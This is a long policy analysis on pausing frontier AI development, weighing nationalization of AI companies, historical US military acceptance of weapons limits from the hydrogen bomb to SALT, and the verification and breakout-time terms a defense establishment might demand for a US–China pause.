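In 2026 the idea of taking over AI companies also gained support on the American left, for different reasons. In June Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill for a one-time 50 percent tax on the stock of the biggest AI companies, according to PYMNTS's *Senate Bill Would Require AI Firms to Yield Half Ownership to Public* (2026). The companies would pay the tax in shares to a new sovereign wealth fund, giving the public half ownership of each company.

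In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026), Bruce Schneier, a security expert, and Nathan Sanders propose that the government turn the companies into national laboratories under democratic control if investors give up on them. They doubt that frontier models will ever make enough money, because each one is expensive to train and loses most of its value within months, when a better one appears.

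In *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, the journalist Spencer Ackerman (2026) argues for taking AI companies without paying for them. He calls AI a weapon of mass destruction in the hands of a few oligarchs and sees the Defense Production Act as a way to seize it. The Act does not authorize this, because Congress let its powers to requisition property lapse in 1953, and the Constitution requires the government to pay for property it takes. In 1952 the Supreme Court stopped President Truman from seizing steel mills during the Korean War without authority from Congress.

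Partial ownership has more political support. Trump told reporters in June that a partnership between the government and AI companies "would be a beautiful thing", as Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*. The government had already taken a stake of about 10 percent in the chipmaker Intel in 2025.

Supporters of free markets object to government control of AI. In R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Adam Thierer argues that every major technological revolution leads to calls for central control in the name of safety, security or jobs. That is a reason to be suspicious of such calls, but it does not show that they are always wrong. For example, few people today would want private companies to own nuclear weapons.

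Kimball (2026), in *Bernie Sanders wants the government to own AI companies*, warns that public ownership would give the government an incentive to make sure AI companies never fail. A fund that owned half of each company would lose money if a pause lowered the companies' share prices. Legislators who had promised voters the returns would have a new reason to keep development going, even if they had supported public ownership because they feared AI.

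### Why one project might be easier to stop

A pause imposed by law on private companies works only if all of them obey. If five companies each have an independent 95 percent chance of obeying, the chance that all five obey is about 77 percent. A single government-led project avoids this problem, but the government must first want to stop.

Suppose there is a 40 percent chance that the government would order five private companies to pause, and a 77 percent chance that all five would comply. The chance of a working pause is then about 31 percent (0.40 × 0.77). Now suppose the government owned the only project. A pause would be slightly more likely if there were a 35 percent chance that the government would stop the project, and much less likely if that chance were 20 percent. These numbers are made up, but with five fairly obedient companies, consolidation makes a pause more likely only if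 it reduces the government's willingness to stop by less than about a quarter.

A single project could also apply one set of rules about when to stop. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that Anthropic's safety policy allowed the company to lower its safeguards if a less careful competitor was overtaking it. A single project would have no domestic competitor to overtake it, although it would still have foreign ones.

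Security is the other main argument for consolidation. If a rival can steal the leader's models, it gains an advantage while the leader is paused. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a RAND finding that companies may be unable to stop well-resourced states from stealing model weights without government help. But government control does not guarantee security. The physicist Klaus Fuchs passed details of the plutonium bomb from Los Alamos to the Soviet Union, whose first bomb closely copied the American design. The government could also help companies with security without merging them.

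### Why it might be harder

A classified project would cut off much of the evidence that could persuade a government to stop. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) study models that developers use only internally, and expect these to include the most capable ones. They argue that outsiders cannot confidently judge these models' risks from public evidence, and that many of their concerns would remain if the government softly nationalized the companies.

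The public learned about the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face because OpenAI disclosed it and METR published an investigation. If a classified project had a similar incident, the victims might never learn who had attacked them. Many signers of the AI workers' letter that summer would probably have stayed silent if their jobs had depended on a security clearance.

Internal critics would have less protection than it seems. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that nobody has tested whether whistleblower law covers the channels through which federal employees formally dissent. Contractors are protected when they report a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety. That would be hard to prove for a model that hasn't yet caused harm, so the report suggests lowering the standard to a reasonable belief.

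A project built to win would also choose and promote people who believe in winning. Its directors would have asked Congress for money by describing the danger of losing, and if they paused, they would have to explain why to the same legislators. Private companies face pressure from investors, but they can also lose customers, employees and lawsuits if their products seem dangerous. A classified project has few customers and is much harder to sue.

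Foreign governments would also notice the merger. Katzke and Futerman expect that a secret push for superintelligence would alarm rivals enough to provoke sabotage or war, and even a milder reaction could cancel the merger's benefits. In the racing model of Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.4 give a 50 percent chance of disaster. If a merged project raised the lead to 0.3 but doubled the enmity, the chance would rise to about 63 percent.

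According to the Cairo Review, whether Washington and Beijing take total control of their AI laboratories will depend on how each perceives the risks and on sudden leaps in AI. An American takeover would probably push Beijing toward doing the same. The two governments would then control everyone needed for an agreement, but they would be negotiating over secret military programs.

### The Manhattan Project after Germany's defeat

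The original Manhattan Project lost its main reason for existing before it built a bomb. Many of its scientists had joined because they feared that Germany would build one first. In late 1944 Alsos, an Allied intelligence mission, found papers in Strasbourg showing that Germany was far from having a weapon. Germany surrendered in May 1945. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed Los Alamos, later testified that his staff had never worked harder to speed up the project than after the surrender. They tested the first bomb in July, and the United States dropped two on Japan in August.

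Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, left Los Alamos at the end of 1944 because Germany no longer posed a nuclear threat. He is the only scientist known to have resigned from Los Alamos for that reason, and he agreed not to tell his colleagues why he was leaving. In July 1945 Leo Szilard and dozens of other scientists in Chicago petitioned Truman not to use the bomb before giving Japan a proper chance to surrender. The petition went through the Army, which held it back, and Truman seems never to have seen it.

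Truman had the power to stop the Manhattan Project, but he received his first full briefing in late April 1945, less than two weeks after becoming president. By then the government had spent most of the project's $2 billion, and nobody formally asked him whether to continue.

The Manhattan Project is limited evidence that a government AI project would continue after its rival fell out of the race, because the United States was still at war with Japan. American planners had considered Japanese targets since 1943, and officials expected the bomb to save American lives. It might be harder to justify continuing an AI project in peacetime after learning that China was far behind. But the United States also built up its nuclear arsenal in peacetime. Congress gave the bomb program to a civilian agency, the Atomic Energy Commission, and the arsenal still grew from about a dozen bombs in 1947 to more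 than 18,000 by 1960.

Governments can cancel large projects despite foreign competition. In 1971 Congress stopped paying for Boeing's supersonic airliner, although the Soviet Union and an Anglo-French partnership were already flying theirs. But Boeing's airliner offered no military advantage, and opponents had spent years publicly criticizing its cost and noise. People outside a classified AI project would not know enough to run a similar campaign.

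### The dispute over the analogy

Officials often compare AI development to the Manhattan Project. Energy Secretary Chris Wright called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2" in February 2025. Rebecca Gibbons, a scholar of nuclear nonproliferation, thinks this comparison has had too little scrutiny. *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons 2026) examines it, along with comparisons between nuclear and AI safety and between the ways people control the two technologies. Gibbons concludes that the government needs space and time to deal with the threats from advanced AI, whereas the usual lesson from the Manhattan Project is that the government needs to hurry.

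Gibbons uses the nuclear comparison to warn against giving one person enormous responsibility. An American president alone can decide to launch nuclear weapons, and the head of an AI company can decide to release a model that others might use to cause great harm. Nationalization alone would not solve this problem, because it would transfer decisions about the most dangerous models from several executives to a president who already controls the nuclear arsenal. A board with real authority, like the one Hastings-Woodhouse proposes, would matter more than who owns the company.

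The economic historian Adam Tooze rejects the analogy for a different reason. In *Against historic normalization* (2026), he argues that private greed and risky finance drive AI, whereas the government paid for the atomic bomb. Halting AI development now might crash the stock market, which winding down the Manhattan Project would not have done. This risk gives politicians a strong reason to avoid a halt, whatever they think about China.

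Public ownership would remove only part of the financial pressure against a pause. If the state owned the laboratories, a pause could no longer wipe out their shareholders. Chipmakers, power companies and the lenders behind data centers would still lose business, and their investors include many people with pensions.

### Whether the government could run one

A government-led project could stop in time only if its officials understood the AI systems they were overseeing. The Pentagon's record on a much smaller task is discouraging. In October 2026, Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office, published a review of the department's "Responsible AI" program, which is meant to make AI systems safe and trustworthy. As of February, the office in charge had filled only three of its ten authorized posts, Oliverio (2026) reported in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace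 with department's ambitions*. By April, 29 of the 64 tasks in the department's 2022 plan were still incomplete.

The council that coordinates this work across the department did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials said they had been busy with other things, including guidance on generative AI. Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026) reports that four parts of the department told the auditors they had run into problems during the gap that meetings would have helped with. The department accepted GAO's recommendations to fix the staffing and give the council a charter.

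The Pentagon reported 378 uses of AI in February, or 126 for each of the three people in post, though the armed services and defense agencies are supposed to do most of the work themselves. The office also writes guidance for military users and would not necessarily run a frontier project. But even a full staff of ten would be tiny for a department that wants AI in every part of its work, so the figures reflect its priorities as well as a hiring problem.

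The office is also partly meant to speed up military use of AI. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* describes a division that tests AI to build trust in it, so that the armed forces will adopt it faster, and that also eases policy barriers. Under Hegseth's January strategy, responsible AI means using models free of company policies that might limit lawful military uses. The office's parent organization had reported to the deputy secretary, but in August 2025 the department placed it under Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering and the official who dismissed the extinction warning in September.

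A president who treated AI as a national emergency could bring in the expertise the government lacks, as General Leslie Groves did for the Manhattan Project. The Army had little expertise in nuclear physics in 1942, so he recruited scientists and hired contractors. Most of the people able to judge a safety case for a frontier model already work for the companies the government would take over, or for the few outside groups that check them. The project would need to recruit from both, and every evaluator it hired from METR or a university would leave one fewer person able to criticize it from outside.

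## When militaries have accepted limits on powerful weapons

Several times, American presidents have considered giving up a powerful weapon, or the tests that would improve one, and the armed forces have usually objected. The government has since declassified many of the memos in which the Joint Chiefs of Staff (the heads of the armed services and their chairman) explained what they wanted. Five decisions between 1949 and 1972 show when their objections prevailed and what they accepted in exchange. Russia has opened far less of the Soviet record, so most of this evidence is American.

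### What armed forces want

The political scientist Barry Posen examined British, French and German war planning between the world wars in *The Sources of Military Doctrine* (1984). He argued that armed forces, like other large organizations, try to grow, guard their independence and reduce uncertainty. Offensive plans serve all three goals, because an attacker chooses the time and place of battle, needs more equipment and is harder for civilians to supervise. Civilians tend to step in when they feel threatened. In the late 1930s, for example, British ministers made the Royal Air Force spend more on fighters, although its commanders preferred bombers.

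Scott Sagan, another political scientist, applied similar reasoning to nuclear weapons in the 1990s. He argued that officers are more likely than civilians to think war inevitable and to favor striking first, and that they can neglect the forces deterrence needs. In the 1950s the US Air Force preferred bombers to long-range missiles, and senior admirals showed little interest in missile submarines until civilians pressed them.

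Services also compete with each other. The Office of the Secretary of Defense's official history, *The Formative Years, 1947–1950*, describes fierce fights over scarce funds, especially between the Air Force and the Navy. A new weapon can determine which service gets the money. But the services have a reason to hide their disagreements. According to Poole's *The Joint Chiefs of Staff and National Policy, 1969–1972* (2013), General Earle Wheeler, chairman of the Joint Chiefs from 1964 to 1970, thought that divided positions only invited civilian interference. A president may therefore hear a united refusal even when some officers would accept a limit.

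Militaries also have reasons to welcome some limits. Commanders want weapons that work when ordered to and only then. They plan ships and missiles that will serve for 30 years, which is easier if they know roughly what a rival will have. In WGBH's *SALT I Negotiations*, an interviewee who took part on the military side says the Joint Chiefs only ever opposed arms reductions that were unequal or unverifiable. The Chiefs' memos from the time show more resistance.

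### The hydrogen bomb, 1949–1950

After the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, American officials debated whether to rush to develop a hydrogen bomb, which they called the "Super". The Atomic Energy Commission (1949), the civilian agency in charge of nuclear weapons, told President Truman that one such bomb could obliterate 100 square miles or more. It asked a committee of scientists chaired by J. Robert Oppenheimer for advice.

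The General Advisory Committee (1949) gave the hydrogen bomb a better than even chance of working within five years, but every member who attended opposed an all-out effort to build it. Six of them wanted the United States to renounce it unconditionally. They argued that American work on the bomb would not deter the Soviets from building one, and that the United States could answer a Soviet hydrogen bomb with its large stock of atomic bombs. Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi wanted the president to invite other countries to join a pledge not to build it. They thought existing instruments would probably detect the test that any country would need before it had a working bomb, even without inspections.

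The committee still recommended faster work on atomic weapons for the battlefield, studies of how to produce more bomb material, and new reactors. It also strongly favored "boosted" bombs, which use a little fusion fuel to make an atomic explosion more powerful.

In November the Joint Chiefs of Staff (1949) told the defense secretary that it would be "intolerable" for the Soviet Union to have a hydrogen bomb if the United States did not. They wanted to find out whether the weapon could work, and expected it to deter war and add to their offensive options. They wrote that these considerations decisively outweighed any moral objections. They added that a unilateral American decision would not prevent others from building the bomb, but did not mention the mutual pledge that Fermi and Rabi had proposed. Lewis Strauss, one of the five members of the Atomic Energy Commission, made the same case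 against renouncing the weapon "unilaterally" in his *Letter to President Harry S Truman* (1949).

Most of the commissioners sided with the scientists, but the decision was Truman's. On January 31, 1950, after meeting for about seven minutes with his three main advisers on the question, he ordered the work to go ahead. His *Statement by the President on the Hydrogen Bomb* (1950) said the work would continue until the world had a satisfactory plan for international control of atomic energy.

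Truman also ordered the policy review that became the National Security Council's *NSC 68* (1950). The paper that recommended this review raised the question of whether a program to test the hydrogen bomb's feasibility would prejudge the decision to build it. In practice it did, because the scientists had said that only a full test would settle whether the bomb was feasible, and that required making the weapon. The United States exploded its first hydrogen device in November 1952 and soon had usable bombs.

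The Chiefs were right that American restraint alone would not have stopped the Soviets, who had begun their own research before Truman decided. They tested a bomb with some fusion fuel in 1953 and a full hydrogen bomb in 1955. Yet Herbert York, the first director of the Livermore weapons laboratory, concludes in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* that the scientists' advice was basically correct. The two judgments are compatible because the United States could have kept researching, waited for a Soviet test and relied on its atomic bombs while it caught up. Washington never proposed Fermi and Rabi's pledge to Moscow, so their idea remains untested.

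### The test moratorium, 1958–1961

By the late 1950s, radioactive fallout had turned many people against nuclear testing. In *Nuclear Testing* (April 1958), the Joint Chiefs of Staff opposed a halt unless it was part of a wider disarmament plan that also stopped weapons production. Neither the United States nor the Soviet Union was close to agreeing to such a plan, so this condition amounted to a refusal.

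President Eisenhower went ahead anyway, announcing in August that the United States would suspend tests for a year if the Soviet Union did too. He didn't need the Senate's approval because there was no treaty. Both countries hurried to test before the deadline, and American crews in Nevada carried out 37 tests in the last seven weeks. By early November the testing had stopped.

The halt on nuclear tests did not limit warhead production. Between 1958 and 1961 the American stockpile roughly tripled, from about 7,300 warheads to about 22,200, as factories built already-tested designs. The military had no inspectors or agreed text to rely on, and no promise about what would happen if the Soviets resumed testing. At the end of 1959 Eisenhower declared the United States free to test again, but said he would give notice first.

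The National Security Archive, a research group that publishes declassified documents, describes pressure on both the US and Soviet governments to resume nuclear testing. Khrushchev was the first to do so, announcing the decision on August 30, 1961, during a crisis over Berlin. Soviet tests began two days later, and more than 50 followed in about two months, including the largest nuclear explosion in history. Soviet engineers must have been preparing while the country's diplomats were still discussing a permanent test ban in Geneva.

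The United States resumed underground tests within about two weeks, but its first new series in the atmosphere did not begin until April 1962. There is no good evidence that the Soviet Union tested secretly during the moratorium. It prepared to resume testing while still complying, which gave it a head start of several months. After 1961 American commanders worried about readiness as much as about hidden tests.

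### The Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1963

#### Three inspections or seven

In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were again negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismographs could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, so inspectors would need to visit some of the sites. Khrushchev offered three visits a year, and Washington wanted seven. Daley (2026) points out in *Proving the Negative* that neither number came from a technical expert. Each was a political judgment about how much uncertainty a government should accept. Inspections would also give the visitors an opportunity to spy.

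Suppose that instruments recorded 60 ambiguous tremors a year on Soviet territory and inspectors visited some of them at random. The chance of catching a single secret test would be 5 percent with three visits and about 12 percent with seven. If the Soviet Union needed five secret tests to learn anything useful, the chance of catching at least one would be 23 percent with three visits and 47 percent with seven. The real odds of detection would be better, because inspectors would choose the most suspicious tremors. Neither three nor seven visits would guarantee detection, and the right number depended on how many secret tests would matter and how much risk of exposure would deter cheating.

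A compromise would probably not have satisfied the Joint Chiefs of Staff. In the spring of 1963, they wrote that the Soviets could develop important weapons through underground tests too small for American instruments to detect. They opposed any treaty that did not let the United States test below the same detection threshold (Joint Chiefs of Staff, 1963).

Negotiators left underground tests out of the treaty, which removed the need for the inspections that worried Moscow, according to the JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*. The two sides then agreed on July 25, after only 12 days of talks, to ban tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water.

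#### From objection to support

During those talks, the Joint Chiefs of Staff privately told the defense secretary in their *Unsigned Memorandum to McNamara* (1963) that a limited ban would be "militarily disadvantageous" and that only "overriding nonmilitary considerations" could justify accepting one. They thought the Soviets knew more than the United States about very large bombs and might learn still more by cheating, for instance with an occasional test in deep space.

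They also doubted that the United States would respond to a violation even if it detected one. Before it could withdraw, its own experts would have to agree that a violation had happened, the evidence would have to persuade world opinion, and officials would have to show that the damage to security justified leaving despite pressure from friendly countries.

Less than four weeks later, on August 12, the Chiefs supported the treaty. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *JCS Statement on the Three-Environment Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* sets out four conditions for an acceptable ban:

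- The Soviet Union must not have, or be able to gain, a significant advantage that the United States could not overcome under the treaty.
- Successful cheating must not seriously affect the balance of military power.
- The United States must be able to withdraw without undue delay.
- If the treaty fell short on Soviet advantage or on cheating, it had to bring adequate benefits elsewhere.

By their own account the treaty did fall short. The United States would not overtake the Soviet lead in very large bombs, while the Soviets could probably catch up in small battlefield weapons by testing underground. The Chiefs accepted it because it might deepen the split between Moscow and Beijing and slow the spread of nuclear weapons. They also judged that cheating would matter little if the government adopted four safeguards:

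- comprehensive and aggressive underground testing, to improve American weapons in every important area;
- modern laboratories and research programs that would attract and keep good scientists;
- the facilities and resources to resume tests in the atmosphere promptly, if national security required it or the Soviets broke the treaty;
- better means of monitoring the treaty, detecting violations and following Soviet and Chinese nuclear activity.

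Washington could grant all of these without asking Moscow, so the negotiators did not have to reopen the treaty. Besides guarding against the Soviet Union, the safeguards addressed what the Chiefs said worried them most, that "euphoria in the West" would weaken the will to spend on defense.

#### What the safeguards bought

The Congressional Research Service's *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty* reports that the Chiefs made their support conditional on the safeguards. But the president had also committed himself to the treaty, and General Curtis LeMay, the Air Force chief, told senators that he would probably have opposed it if the government had not already signed it. The safeguards may have persuaded the Chiefs, or they may have given the Chiefs something to show for accepting a treaty they could no longer stop.

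A promise of intensive underground testing helped the Limited Test Ban Treaty in the Senate. In the debate, *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (1963), a senator reported that the government had made this promise to the Foreign Relations Committee. He added that the physicist Edward Teller was the only committee witness who thought the treaty's risks outweighed its benefits. The Senate approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19 on September 24, 1963, and it took effect on October 10 (Nuclear Museum, *Limited or Partial Test Ban Treaty (LTBT/PTBT)*, 2016).

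The Limited Test Ban Treaty ended most of the radioactive fallout but did not slow the development of weapons. Underground testing increased, according to Gerber (2023) in *Nuclear Powers Sign the Limited Test Ban Treaty*, and most of the roughly 1,050 American nuclear tests took place after 1963. The United States also improved its monitoring, and a week after the treaty took effect it launched the first two satellites built to detect nuclear explosions in space. A 1963 estimate in the records of the State Department's Office of the Historian suggests that cheating was already hard, because a violator would have had to keep its tests to a few kilotons at most to be confident of escaping detection.

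Safeguards can win military support for a treaty without securing its ratification. The Arms Control Association's *1999 CTBT Safeguards* describes how President Clinton revived safeguards in 1995 for a treaty banning all nuclear tests, including underground ones. By then the Joint Chiefs supported the ban. The Senate rejected the treaty in 1999, partly because many senators doubted that the laboratories could keep warheads reliable without any tests. Senators had not faced that question in 1963, because the laboratories could keep testing underground.

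### Missile defense and missiles, 1972

The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) produced two agreements in May 1972. The University of Virginia Press' *Nixon and Arms Control* describes them as a treaty of unlimited duration on defenses against ballistic missiles and an interim agreement that froze certain offensive forces for five years. The treaty allowed each side two defensive sites with 100 interceptors each. The interim agreement left the Soviet Union with more missile launchers than the United States, which had more warheads and bombers.

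The Chiefs had little influence on the bargaining. Poole describes them as increasingly isolated and even ignored, while the Vietnam War took money from their other programs. President Nixon and his national security adviser, Henry Kissinger, settled the main points through a private channel to Moscow. In July 1971 Defense Secretary Melvin Laird warned that Soviet missile programs could end American parity. Later that month Admiral Elmo Zumwalt wrote to Laird on the Chiefs' behalf that the country might find itself "frozen in a position of serious strategic inferiority", according to *SALT's Rise and Fall* (Arms Control Wonk, 2012) by the arms control historian Michael Krepon.

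Laird and the Chiefs endorsed the agreements but found them acceptable only with vigorous research and modernization of the permitted forces, according to an analysis reprinted by the National Institute for Public Policy (2022). They wanted money for the B-1 bomber and for the submarine and missile program that became Trident. Krepon adds cruise missiles to the list. The agreement allowed all this because Article IV, as reprinted in the National Academies' *SALT I Interim Agreement*, let both sides modernize and replace their missiles.

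The Chiefs again wanted monitoring in return for accepting limits. Three days after the signing, they produced a paper on how to carry out the measures they had proposed. The Department of the Air Force's *Memorandum for Colonel Bradburn* (1972) lists the paper's subjects, which include monitoring systems and ways to detect interference with the satellites and other equipment that checked compliance.

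The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty restricted the American military less than it seemed to. Officials in Kissinger's office expected critics to complain that it left the country with a "worthless" defense of its missiles, and planned to reply that Congress would not pay for a full defense anyway (*Special SALT Briefing Notes*, 1972). They also expected the SALT agreements to slow Soviet missile building while American programs continued. The United States finished one missile defense site, in North Dakota, and shut it down within months.

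Only two senators voted against the treaty, but the two countries shifted their competition to areas the agreements did not cover. According to the OSD Historical Office, which writes the Pentagon's official history, the Soviet Union built larger, more accurate missiles with several warheads each, which came to threaten America's land-based missiles. The United States had already begun putting several warheads on its own missiles. Krepon concludes that both sides' modernization undid much of what the limits had achieved.

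The military also did not get everything it had asked for. President Carter canceled the B-1 in 1977, and President Reagan revived it four years later. Leaving the defense establishment out had made the first agreement easier to reach, but it made the next one harder. Krepon thinks officials who felt manipulated by Nixon's secrecy became harsh critics of the second agreement. That agreement was already in trouble in the Senate when it was ready in 1979, and the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan ended its chances of ratification.

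### Biological weapons, 1969

On November 25, 1969, Nixon renounced biological weapons. He extended the renunciation to toxins the following February, and the United States destroyed its stockpile over the next three years while continuing defensive research. According to *Biological warfare*, a book review in Issues in Science and Technology, the program had just succeeded after 25 years of effort. Technical failure therefore does not explain the decision.

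The Joint Chiefs wanted to keep the ability to retaliate with biological weapons. Laird, who had asked for a review of the program, favored ending it. Nixon could overrule the Chiefs without consulting the Senate, and he gave up little because the United States could answer a biological attack with nuclear weapons. Biological weapons were also unreliable and hard to control. They took days to make anyone ill, depended on the wind and might infect the attacker's own troops. A small branch of the Army ran most of the program, and no service relied on it for its main mission. Officials also wanted to keep such weapons from spreading.

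The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 extended the ban to other countries but provided for no routine inspections. After signing it, the Soviet Union secretly expanded its program, which employed tens of thousands of people and included Biopreparat, a network of nominally civilian pharmaceutical institutes. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat, and the United States suspected otherwise but could not prove it. The first senior scientist to defect from the program described it in 1989, and President Yeltsin of Russia admitted to it in 1992.

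The Soviet Union had thus cheated for nearly two decades with few repercussions. It also gained little military advantage over the United States, because the American nuclear arsenal still deterred an attack. By the standard the Chiefs had set in 1963, the ban failed badly on detecting violations but might still have passed on their consequences. If a limit covered a weapon that could overcome nuclear deterrence, deterrence would not offer the same protection against undetected cheating.

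### What the five cases have in common

| | What the limit would rule out | What the military kept or gained | Chiefs' position | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hydrogen bomb | A weapon that might have been decisive | More and better atomic bombs | Opposed the limit | Truman rejected it |
| Test moratorium | All test explosions | Production of existing designs | Opposed | Eisenhower imposed it, and it lasted under three years |
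| Test ban treaty | Tests above ground | Underground tests and three other safeguards | Accepted | Still in force |
| SALT | Large missile defenses, more launchers | New submarines, a bomber, cruise missiles | Accepted | Missile defense limits lasted until 2002 |
| Biological weapons | A weapon with little use to a nuclear power | Defensive research | Opposed a full ban | Nixon imposed it, and the Soviets cheated |

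The Joint Chiefs accepted a limit only when a president had already committed himself and they could keep improving their forces in some other way. When a president could act alone, as in 1958 and 1969, he ignored their objections. In 1963 and 1972 they could demand something in return for their support, because Congress had to approve the agreements and senators asked them whether the country would be safe.

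The hydrogen bomb is the closest match to a late pause. It was the only case in which the Chiefs thought a rival's sole possession of the weapon would be intolerable. The committee offered better atomic bombs, but the Chiefs did not see these as a substitute. Truman had a serious proposal for mutual restraint, with a plausible way to detect violations, but he did not try it.

#### The cases that are missing

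Five well-documented decisions are a poor sample. Presidents tend to propose limits they think they can win support for, so the record contains few cases where the military would have refused outright. When officials reject a limit early, historians have no treaty and few public arguments to study.

The United States and the Soviet Union failed to agree on a ban on missiles that carry several warheads, each aimed at a different target. The United States first tested these missiles in 1968 and began deploying them in 1970, during the SALT negotiations. Washington proposed a ban that required on-site inspections, which Moscow was sure to refuse. Moscow proposed one that would have let it continue the testing it needed to catch up. Neither side pressed for a ban, and Kissinger later said he wished he had thought more carefully about a world with such missiles. The weapon was nearly ready, the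 United States was ahead, and the Pentagon wanted it. All three would probably be true of AI in a late pause.

Counting it alongside the hydrogen bomb makes the record look worse, because the two weapons that the military most wanted and expected to have soon both went ahead. Missile defense was also close to deployment in 1972, but many scientists and legislators doubted it would work. The expected military benefit seems to matter more than how close the weapon is to deployment.

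The Chiefs wrote for superiors who controlled their budgets and careers, and they used the August 1963 statement to prepare for public testimony. Officers who want new programs have a reason to say that a treaty is safe only with those programs. The change in the Chiefs' position between July and August is therefore good evidence of what they were willing to trade, but weaker evidence of what they believed.

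### How far the comparison with AI holds

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that use nuclear history to think about AI. Critics of the comparison object that AI has uses across the economy, that private companies develop it, that it is hard to detect and that people disagree about its dangers. Hatz replies that the comparison can be useful even where the technologies differ, because we can also learn from policies that worked for nuclear weapons but would fail for AI. The five cases are most useful for this kind of lesson.

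#### Commercial ownership

In 1963 the American government could order a stop to nuclear testing and pay the scientists to keep working. A halt in commercial AI would cost shareholders money that a defense budget might not replace. If the Pentagon wanted research to continue during a halt, it would also have to decide what the companies could do with the results.

Private ownership of AI has two advantages for a pause. The heads of the biggest AI companies have asked for slower development, whereas Teller, the best-known weapons scientist in 1963, campaigned against the test ban. Outsiders can also study commercial models directly, but nobody outside the government could study a warhead that way.

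#### Software that copies

The SALT agreements limited missile silos and submarines, which satellites could count, but a government that promised to delete an AI model could not easily prove that no copy remained. A thief with enough chips could also run a stolen model, whereas a spy who stole a bomb design in the 1940s still needed plutonium and a large industry to use it.

Biological weapons are a closer parallel to AI. A laboratory can regrow a whole stock from one vial, and the Soviet program hid among factories that had ordinary civilian uses. That program lasted for nearly 20 years under a treaty that banned such weapons but had no inspections. Frontier models are still trained in large data centers, which are easier to find than fermenters, but a missile is harder to hide than a finished model.

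#### No visible test

Fermi and Rabi's pledge relied on hydrogen bombs needing a test that foreign instruments would probably detect. Testing an AI model leaves no such trace, so rivals might not learn what the model can do until its owner uses it.

Daley thinks governments could monitor the computing used for training instead, because data centers and their power supplies are visible. An agreement could require operators to keep records of how they use their chips, and special hardware might confirm those records without revealing details of the training. He considers this promising but warns that inspectors who can see enough to confirm compliance may also learn things that would help in a war.

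In 1963 Moscow worried that inspections would reveal its secrets, and better technology may not remove that worry for AI. Improved analysis of the records would catch more violations but would also let the other side infer more about the models. If governments then reveal less, domestic opponents of the agreement can use the added uncertainty to demand stricter checks. The 1963 negotiators avoided a similar problem by exempting the tests they could not verify. An AI agreement that exempted whatever inspectors could not see might exempt the most dangerous work.

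#### Rough equality

Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, draws on the late 1950s and early 1960s to argue for a new détente between Washington and Beijing, built on AI arms control. The original détente rested partly on each superpower's ability to destroy the other, which made small advantages less valuable. According to research Hatz cites, the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty likewise became possible only after the superpowers were vulnerable to each other.

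Daley doubts that AI offers the same basis for limits, because a country that expects a lasting lead has little reason to accept inspections. In 1963, the Joint Chiefs could tolerate secret Soviet tests because they thought the tests would barely change the balance of power. In a late pause, they would have to reach the same conclusion about secret AI development, even though both governments would expect AI to overturn that balance.

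## Terms on which a defense establishment could accept a late pause

In 1963 the Joint Chiefs of Staff accepted a test ban in exchange for four safeguards. Defense officials facing a late pause in AI would probably ask for more. They would want the rival to stop too, with inspectors to verify it. They would want to keep the AI they already use, continue secret research, stay ready to restart and hold on to any lead. They might also insist on a short term and a role in enforcement. Some of these demands would make a pause safer, but others could exempt most of the work it was meant to stop.

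### Binding the rival

A pause that also bound China would address the Pentagon's complaint about "unilateral disarmament", and defense officials would want both countries to stop on the same day. But negotiating the text would delay the pause, and companies would keep training new models in the meantime.

In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), Eli Lifland, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, prefers the opposite order. He wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that it is serious, and then to negotiate hard. The United States would resume research only if China seemed determined to race regardless.

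How much of its lead the United States would lose in a pause depends on how fast China could catch up. *How to pace the US frontier*, published by AI Futures Project in August 2026, puts the American lead at four to eight months. It estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American companies halted, because much of its progress comes from copying American models and methods. On that estimate, a three-month American halt would use up about a quarter of the lead.

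An agreement between two countries would also leave other countries unbound. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) expect the next closest country to catch up within a couple of years. A defense ministry might accept a two-country pause for a year or so if intelligence agencies watched the rest of the world, but a longer pause would have to bind more governments.

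### How fast a cheat could break out

A defense ministry would judge inspections mainly by whether they could detect a secret violation of the pause within the breakout time, which is how long the violator would need to gain an advantage that matters.

Suppose the rival is six months behind when the pause begins, and a six-month lead would be enough to matter. To gain that lead, it needs 12 months of progress at the pre-pause pace. A hidden project has fewer chips and researchers, so suppose it moves at half that pace and needs 24 months. Suppose also that the other side takes five months to detect the project, two to decide what to do and two to restart its own training. In those nine months, the rival makes four and a half months of progress and is still behind.

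The AI Futures Project's estimate implies that China would progress at roughly half the old pace without American models to copy, since it would take a year to close a gap of about six months. A hidden project might be even slower, unless AI did much of the research. At twice the old pace, the cheat would need only six months, and the response would come three months too late.

| Pace of the secret project | Breakout time | Where the cheat stands after nine months |
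|---|---|---|
| Half the old pace | 24 months | 1.5 months behind |
| The old pace | 12 months | 3 months ahead |
| Twice the old pace | 6 months | 12 months ahead |

If g is the gap at the start, m the lead that matters and s the secret project's speed relative to the old pace, then

breakout time = (g + m) / s

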